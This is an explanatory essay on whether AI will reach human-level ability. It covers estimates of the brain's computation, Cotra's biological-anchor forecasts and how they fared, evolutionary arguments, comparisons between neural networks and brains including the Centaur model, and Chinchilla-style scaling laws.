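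Simulating a brain requires knowing what its cells do with signals, as well as having enough computing power. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. A laptop could run a model that small. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. A wiring map shows which cells connect but leaves out much of what the cells do with the signals. In 2024, researchers published a similar map for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 nerve cells, but the human brain has some 600,000 times as many.

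### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks without copying a particular brain. His main method is based on synapses, the junctions where nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to each other. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses. Each synapse can then release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, and if it gets high enough, that neuron fires.

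The calculation multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach each one, and by the arithmetic needed to model the effect of one spike:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

Uncertainties of 10-fold, 10-fold and 100-fold multiply to a 10,000-fold range in the computing speed required. At the low end, a single graphics chip from 2020 would be more than fast enough. The high end is about a quarter of the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion.

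The synapse count comes from roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The brain's energy use limits how often neurons can fire on average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which is far too high for an average.

The bigger disagreement is about what a synapse computes. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, thinks it matters how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and allows 40 FLOP to compute it. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical at a given release site varies from less than 10% to more than 90%. Carlsmith guesses that this randomness is mostly noise that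 a program could imitate with little computation, but Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, considers it an open question whether the brain uses it in some complicated way. Researchers also disagree about how many different strengths a synapse can have. Some evidence suggests as few as two, and one study found at least 26.

It is also unclear how much computation a neuron does to determine whether to fire. A simple standard model takes about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 10⁶ per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Some neural networks that imitate single neurons need up to 10¹⁰ per neuron, which would bring the total to 10²¹. But engineers designed those networks for accuracy rather than efficiency, so they may use much more computation than a neuron's function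 requires.

Landauer's principle puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most about 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He warns that he may have talked mainly to experts who favour low figures. Still, his estimate would have to be far too low for today's computers to lack the necessary processing power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a conservative figure for a current AI chip, they could together do 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

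### From operations to dates

Producing a mind takes much more computation than running one. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. She defined TAI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

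Her **lifetime anchor** estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI system from the computation a human brain performs by age 32. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at a first attempt and because the figure implied that AI systems of the time should already have been close to transformative. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, her final median was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

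The **evolution anchor** treats the whole history of animals with neurons as the training run. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a tiny worm. If each animal does 10⁴ FLOP/s, the total over a billion years is a few times 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her median estimate was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

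Her estimates for a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain fall between these extremes. Such a network needs more training if it has more parameters, and if it takes longer to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Cotra called this time the horizon. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a company. Her **genome anchor** assumes a long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

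| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these were much too low. To get dates, she projected how quickly computation would become cheaper, how much developers' spending would grow, and how much algorithmic improvements would reduce the computation needed. The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

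### The objection that machines are not brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks forecasts of this kind are worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. In his view, they use computation just as differently, and how much computation a machine needs depends on how much its designers know.

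He is also confident that a good enough designer could match the brain with less computation than it uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one by doing the jobs in turn, but the reverse often doesn't work, because many calculations need the result of one step before the next can start.

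The comparison with watts goes a little too far. A program might reproduce the useful signals between neurons at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is a reason to think that this much computation might be enough for a mind. There is no similar reason for 20 watts. But Yudkowsky is right that knowing how much computation is enough does not give a date, since engineers may need much less, or may have the computers for decades before they have the program. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but defends it as a way to set limits on the date.

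### How the forecasts have done

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that growth in computation would drive AI forward, but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The main mistake was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, not in anything about the brain. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later data put the halving time for leading AI systems at seven or eight months, which is about a threefold improvement a year.

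A simplified version of her calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020 the largest training run had used about 10²³ FLOP, and her medium-horizon estimate was 3 × 10³⁴, or 300 billion times as much. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected in effective computation (actual computation, adjusted for better algorithms) at 3.6-fold a year, and the real growth at 10.7-fold. At the slower rate the gap takes about 21 years to close, and at the faster rate about 11. (Cotra also expected growth to slow down, which pushed her dates later still.)

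By contrast, a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the date by less than four years at the slower rate and by about two at the faster one. Although these forecasts began with neuroscience, their dates depended mostly on economics and engineering. The brain estimates would matter much more if growth in computation stalled, because a factor of 100 might take decades to make up.

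Astra's training gives a rough idea of which anchor was closest. If 100,000 chips ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 days, they did nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms also improved threefold a year for six years, that would count as about 700 times as much in Cotra's model, or somewhat under 10³⁰ FLOP. This lies between her two lowest anchors, to which she gave a combined weight of only 20%. If Astra is AGI, or nearly so, her estimates were mostly too high. However, her own criterion was an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which AI has not yet had.

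In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She cited surprisingly fast progress, and had also decided that a less capable system would be enough to be transformative. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March the best estimate for one model was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

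Other forecasters now rely on measurements of AI itself, the technology they are forecasting, though these methods also have weaknesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the computation needed to automate programming from the length of the tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up engineers at AI companies, and those companies' revenue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

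### Whether a bigger brain was enough

Human evolution also seems to offer a precedent for the scaling claim. If apes became humans mainly by growing bigger brains, perhaps a neural network could become generally intelligent mainly by getting bigger.

The best-known evidence comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist. She dissolves brains into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains the ones from neurons and counts them in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of our perceiving and planning. The total is close to what one would expect for a primate with a brain that size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes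 the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with an unexceptional number of cells for its size.

The human brain also grew quickly. It has roughly tripled in size since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, with most of the growth in the last two or three million years. The whole period spans around 250,000 generations, which leaves little time for many complicated new mechanisms to evolve.

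The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. On this view, the visual cortex differs from the hearing cortex mainly in where its signals come from. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues later redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The hearing cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals behaved as if they could see with it. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. If one circuit can learn such different jobs, evolution might have produced general intelligence just by adding more copies of it.

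But whales make it hard to believe that the number of cells is enough. Researchers have counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice as many as in the human cortex. Pilot whales are clever, and their lack of hands limits what they can build, but there is no sign that they reason better than people. Neanderthals also had brains as big as ours.

The cortex isn't entirely uniform either. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided it into about 50 areas by the arrangement of their cells, and neuroscientists still use his map. Herculano-Houzel herself found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species. The rewired ferrets had a less orderly map of the visual world than normal ones. Thinking also depends on parts of the brain outside the cortex, as Henry Molaison's loss of his hippocampus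 showed.

Some genetic changes in the human lineage affected how neurons connect, not just how many there are. Humans have extra copies of the gene SRGAP2, one of which slows the development of synapses and lets neurons form more of them. Other new genes, such as the NOTCH2NL family, seem to have enlarged the cortex by letting it produce more neurons, which fits the enlargement theory better. The short time since our split from chimpanzees limits how many changes there could have been, but not how important each one was.

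A different explanation is that humans are unusually good at learning from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. People had brains of roughly modern size for more than 200,000 years before anyone invented writing, so much of what adults can do today comes from knowledge that earlier generations collected.

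Culture weakens the argument from brain size, but it may not weaken the scaling claim, because language models learn from the written part of cultural knowledge. The more serious problem is that evolution enlarged the brain of an ape that could already see, climb, remember where the fruit was and learn from a handful of examples. Scaling could fail for a neural network that lacks something the ape had, even if it worked very well for the ape's brain.

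### Why evolution's success proves less than it seems to

People often argue that engineers with foresight should be able to produce intelligence, since blind evolution did. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a selection effect in this argument. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or alternatively on one in 10²⁰. If the universe is big enough, intelligent observers will exist in either case, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Our existence is therefore poor evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

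Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the argument. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This supports the theory that intelligence evolves easily, which preserves much of the argument. Other rules do not, and no rule is generally accepted.

Some other animals provide evidence that avoids the problem. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and it probably had a very simple nervous system. Humans could have existed whether or not octopuses became intelligent, so the octopus's ability to solve problems is fair evidence that evolution can produce that level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. Crows provide similar evidence. But no other animal has reached the human level, so this evidence can't show how hard it was for evolution to get from there to human intelligence.

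The timing of human evolution is weak evidence against more than one very improbable step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Intelligence may have required several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all such steps happen in time, they are evenly spaced on average. Four in five billion years would be about a billion years apart, so two would be very unlikely to fall within the few million years since the split. A single improbable step could have happened at any time, though, so the short interval doesn't rule out one.

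The selection effect also undermines the evolution anchor as an upper limit. Cotra estimated that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP on a planet where it succeeded. If Earth was lucky, repeating the search would typically take many times more. The estimate also covers only computation inside nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of the anchor and works out an alternative from thermodynamics.

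### What brain data can bound

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His figures are likewise a rough upper limit on the speed a computer needs if it has the right program. They are good evidence against the view that AGI is infeasible because computers are too slow. They set no lower limit, so they don't show that AGI requires faster computers.

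Even the upper limit covers only arithmetic. A computer also has to store the strengths of all those synapses and move them quickly. Storing the connections in Eugene Izhikevich's simulation of a network the size of a human brain would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed them at every step.

The amount of computation needed to train an AGI is much less certain than the speed needed to run one. A child learns using about 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody knows how much the child's head start from evolution contributes, which is why Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

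Measurements of the brain also don't supply the program. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple 1970s chip used in early home computers. They could record every signal and disable any transistor, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons in a living human brain. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which its engineers already understood completely.

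## How far artificial neural networks resemble brains and minds

Engineers could not get the brain's program from neuroscience, but they got some useful ideas. Some people take this influence, together with experiments in which neural networks predict brain activity, as a sign that the networks already work somewhat like brains. If they do, one might expect bigger networks to acquire the rest of the brain's abilities.

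### What AI borrowed

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

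The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a program that recognised handwritten characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar design from examples, which produced the convolutional network, the type that did so well on ImageNet in 2012. For example, a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 has an edge in the middle. A detector that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the next layer keeps only the largest number, 9. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the detector gives 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, but the largest number is still 9. The next layer therefore responds to the edge wherever it is in the row, much as a complex cell does.

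Engineers copied only some features of the cortex. A convolutional network uses exactly the same detector at every position, while each cell in the cortex has its own connections. The 2012 network also lacked the cortex's many connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

Psychology contributed connectionism, which explains thinking as the activity of networks of simple units rather than as manipulating symbols by rules. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the movement in the 1980s, working with Geoffrey Hinton, who also had a psychology degree. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method that nearly all of today's networks use to calculate how each weight affects the error. But the method came from calculus, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published its core in 1970 while studying rounding errors in computer programs.

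Rumelhart and McClelland also used a network to explain a mistake that children make. Many English-speaking children first say "went", then say "goed" for a while, and finally return to "went". The network went through similar stages as it learned past tenses. But Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that this depended on the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then suddenly added 410 more, most of them regular. Children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly, so the network probably made the mistake for a different reason than children do.

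Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew partly out of research on animal conditioning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from surprise:

V ← V + α(r − V).

V is the reward the animal expects after a signal such as a bell, r is the reward it gets, and α is how fast it learns. If α is 0.5 and every bell brings one unit of food, V rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that works from moment to moment. In it, the surprise is

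δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess program can use this to learn from a move that improves its position, without waiting for the game to end.

Neuroscientists then found the same equation useful for understanding the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the cells fired in a burst when the juice came. After training, they fired at the signal instead. If Schultz withheld the juice, their firing dipped when it was due. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as δ, which is positive for a pleasant surprise, zero for an expected reward and negative for a missing one. In 2020 researchers from DeepMind and Harvard reported that some dopamine cells in mice are more "optimistic" than others, as in a newer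 algorithm that learns the whole range of likely rewards instead of the average. Researchers still argue about what dopamine does, but this is one of the best-supported resemblances between AI and the brain.

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, owes little to neuroscience. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation, and wanted a design that could process many words at once on parallel chips. Its central operation is called "attention", a term from psychology. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with other words' keys to get scores, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values in those proportions. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the word "cat" might get a share of 0.8 when the network processes "it".

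Human attention selects a few things because people can't deal with everything at once. Attention in a language model compares each word with every earlier word in the text, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. James Whittington and his colleagues showed in 2021 that a modified transformer is mathematically close to some models of the hippocampus, but they found this similarity after transformers had already been invented.

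### Predicting brain activity

Networks could resemble brains even where engineers copied nothing, because two systems that face the same task may arrive at similar solutions. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues tested this in 2014. They recorded from about 300 sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys while showing them 5,760 images of objects. They also trained a convolutional network to recognise objects, without using the recordings. They then tried to predict the response at each site from the activity u of the network's units:

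predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

They chose the weights w to fit the responses to some of the images, and tested the predictions on the others. In the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, the network explained about half of the variance that was not noise, roughly twice as much as earlier models. Across many networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the cells' responses better.

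Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues reported a similar result for language in 2021. They compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. In two of the three sets of recordings, the best models explained nearly all of the variance that was not noise. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) notes that Schrimpf's group presented the models only as simplified approximations of the brain.

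Even that probably overstated how well the models did. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and their colleagues re-examined the recordings in 2024. In the main dataset, people had read short passages in a scanner, and the usual practice was to use some sentences from a passage for fitting and others from the same passage for testing. But scans taken close together in time are alike anyway. A dummy predictor that encoded only this closeness in time did better than the language models and accounted for most of the variance they had explained.

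Newer work also suggests that better performance brings greater resemblance only up to a point. In a 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues tracked language models of eight sizes through training. The models' ability to predict brain activity rose early, as they got better at grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve. In vision, Drew Linsley and his colleagues found in 2023 that as networks became very accurate at recognising objects, they became worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex.

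### Where networks and brains differ

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argued in 2022 that a network's success at predicting responses to photographs is weak evidence of how it sees. Many features go together in photographs. Something shaped like a cat usually has a cat's fur, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of brain cells that respond to shape. Psychologists separate shape from texture by changing one at a time. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When they named one of the two animals, people went by shape about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22% of the time. This particular difference has shrunk as networks have grown, and in 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters went by shape 87% of the time.

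The learning rules seem to differ too. If an input x passes through two connections with strengths w₁ and w₂, the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. To work out how to change w₁, backpropagation multiplies the error by x and by w₂, so changing the first connection requires the strength of the second. No one has found a way for a synapse to get this information. Synapses appear to change mainly according to the activity of the two cells they join, together with chemicals such as dopamine that reach many cells at once. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed that small networks can still learn if fixed random numbers replace w₂ in the calculation, so the brain might approximate backpropagation, but whether it does is unknown.

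Training a large neural network can take far more energy than running a brain. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained Astra drew a kilowatt, together they used that much every two minutes. One reason is that the brain stores the strengths of its connections where it uses them, while a chip has to keep fetching them from memory. This is mainly a difference in hardware, though, and two machines can run the same algorithm with very different amounts of energy.

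### A model of human choices

Researchers can compare the behaviour of networks and people, as well as using brain recordings. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. To build it, they wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by some 60,000 participants, and trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama to predict each choice.

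Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had left out of its training. Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (a geometric average) to the choices these people made, compared with 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. It did better than these models in all but one experiment. Its training included a game in which players take spaceships to other planets in search of treasure, and it also predicted choices well in a version with magic carpets. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur did all these tasks "just like a human subject".

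The evidence from brain scans was weaker. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans of people playing the treasure game better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on scans. But when people read sentences, Centaur's average improvement over Llama in the correlation was 0.007, barely distinguishable from zero.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will usually be right, because the player rarely switches. But if the model played by itself, it would stay with one machine forever. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at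 all. Plain Llama was worse at predicting but switched more as a learner should. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task, but they used different statistics to measure it.

According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. This is a serious problem for a theory of memory, because the limit is one of the main things it has to explain.

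Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the specialised models'. Liu and Ding infer that it relies on superficial patterns and does not really understand the instructions. The false order is a doubtful test, because Centaur's job is to predict what people did, and the rest of the text showed that they had not always pressed J. A more damaging result is that Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments when given only the sequence of key presses, with no description of the task. Some of its success must therefore come from habits in how people press keys.

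Other systems can also match Centaur's predictions without its training. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models information about the treasure game, and some predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur, although the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable. Centaur's weights stay fixed during the game, so they also argue that it doesn't learn as players do. But its predictions can still adapt, because they depend on the earlier rewards in the text.

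The clearest example comes from Binz and colleagues themselves. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find choices that existing theories had failed to predict, then wrote a simple model that combines two rules of thumb, counting the good ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. This model fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. A short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters work in different ways, so the equally good fit cannot show that either works as people do.

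Centaur can still be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped to build Centaur, had AI agents develop theories of a similar product task by experimenting on Centaur instead of people. They used the theories to predict what share of people would choose each product in ten real experiments. The best theory had a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for a well-known rule of thumb. Theories that the agents had developed from those ten experiments were off by about 13. Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator only has to be right about the points on which rival theories disagree.

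### Two clocks

All these comparisons raise a question of logic, which Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out formally. They think that researchers often argue, or let their readers infer, as follows:

1. If a model works as the brain does, it will predict data from brains and behaviour.
2. This model predicts the data.
3. So this model works as the brain does.

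Two systems can produce the same output without working the same way. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look identical from the front and keep the same time, although one has cogs inside and the other a microchip. Nobody could learn how the cogs work by studying the chip.

One could repair the argument by assuming that any model that predicts the data works as the brain does. Guest and Martin reply that researchers don't believe this. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. If fitting human data guaranteed human-like vision, networks that fit the data would not make this mistake. Researchers usually respond by proposing improvements to the network, and seldom question the inference from its earlier successes that it works as the brain does.

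*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, compares two historical attempts at copying. Europeans spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain, and they were right to compare their results with the original property by property, because a material with all the relevant properties of porcelain is porcelain. Engineers in the Eastern Bloc copied IBM's System/360 computers. One computer can do what another does with different parts, so similar parts are not what makes a copy successful. Guest and colleagues conclude that people who believe the brain is a computer should not judge a model of the brain by how similar its structure is.

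The objection is correct as a matter of deduction, but scientists can also treat a good fit as evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model works like the brain, given the data, are

odds before × P(data if it works like the brain) / P(data if it works differently).

Suppose the probability that a model works like the brain starts at 20%. If a model that works like the brain would fit the data 90% of the time and one that works differently would fit 60% of the time, a good fit raises that probability only to 27%. If the model that works differently would fit 10% of the time, a good fit raises the probability to 69%. Guest and Martin accept that data can support a theory but warn that probabilistic arguments also need true premises about how models relate to brains. The disagreement is then about how often a model that works differently would fit the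 data anyway.

Shared peculiarities are better evidence that a network works like a brain than a high average score, which systems with different mechanisms could also achieve. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design strange images meant to make particular sites in a monkey's visual cortex unusually active. Most of the sites responded more strongly than they had to any ordinary picture in the study. This would be hard to achieve with a model that had nothing in common with the monkey's visual system. The language recordings are much weaker evidence, because a dummy predictor containing no language could fit them.

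### What resemblance would show about AGI

The evidence supports a partial resemblance, strongest for some stages of vision and for learning from reward. This does little to show that networks will gain the other human abilities. A macaque's visual cortex resembles ours far more closely than any network does, and macaques also have dopamine cells that respond to unexpected rewards, but they can't do algebra or write contracts. Since these close resemblances don't give macaques general intelligence, we can't expect looser ones to give it to networks.

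AGI also does not require artificial networks to resemble brains if different mechanisms can produce the same abilities. In AlKhamissi's study, the language models kept getting better at reasoning after they stopped becoming more brain-like. Showing that a network learns by an unnatural rule or remembers more digits than people can is a good argument against it as a theory of the mind, but it does not show that the network will fail to match people at mental work.

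Resemblance matters more to arguments from analogy, such as the argument that networks will become generally intelligent by growing, as ape brains may have done. The fact that networks and brains detect edges in a similar way is weak evidence for that argument. Differences can also suggest which abilities networks may lack. The hippocampus helps people remember an event after experiencing it once, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. This difference is a good reason to test whether a model can retain what it learns while in use, but engineers might provide that ability by a method the brain does not use.

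## The evidence from scaling

If networks can match people without working like brains, evidence about brains can't show how capable larger networks will become. Researchers get the main evidence for the scaling claim by training networks of many sizes, measuring how the results change, and extrapolating the trend to larger networks.

### Scaling laws

Researchers fit scaling laws to the results of many training runs and use them to predict the error of a larger model. For a language model, the error is usually the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens (words or parts of words) the model predicts. Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of about 1.95.

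*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law when developers increase the parameters, training data or computation, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference.

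Developers then built much bigger models without training them on much more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's group had recommended making the model 5.5 times as big but the training data only 1.8 times as big. Hoffmann's group, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Kaplan's group had used the same training schedule for long and short runs, which made the short runs look worse than they needed to.

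Hoffmann's group summarised their results in a formula for the loss L:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee".
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
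- B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. The two models need about the same amount of computation to train. Hoffmann's group built the smaller one, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher, as predicted.

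The formula held up better than its coefficients in later checks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The new values barely change Chinchilla's predicted loss, which is now 1.97, but they leave less room for improvement because they raise the floor, E, and more than halve the part of the loss that extra data could remove.

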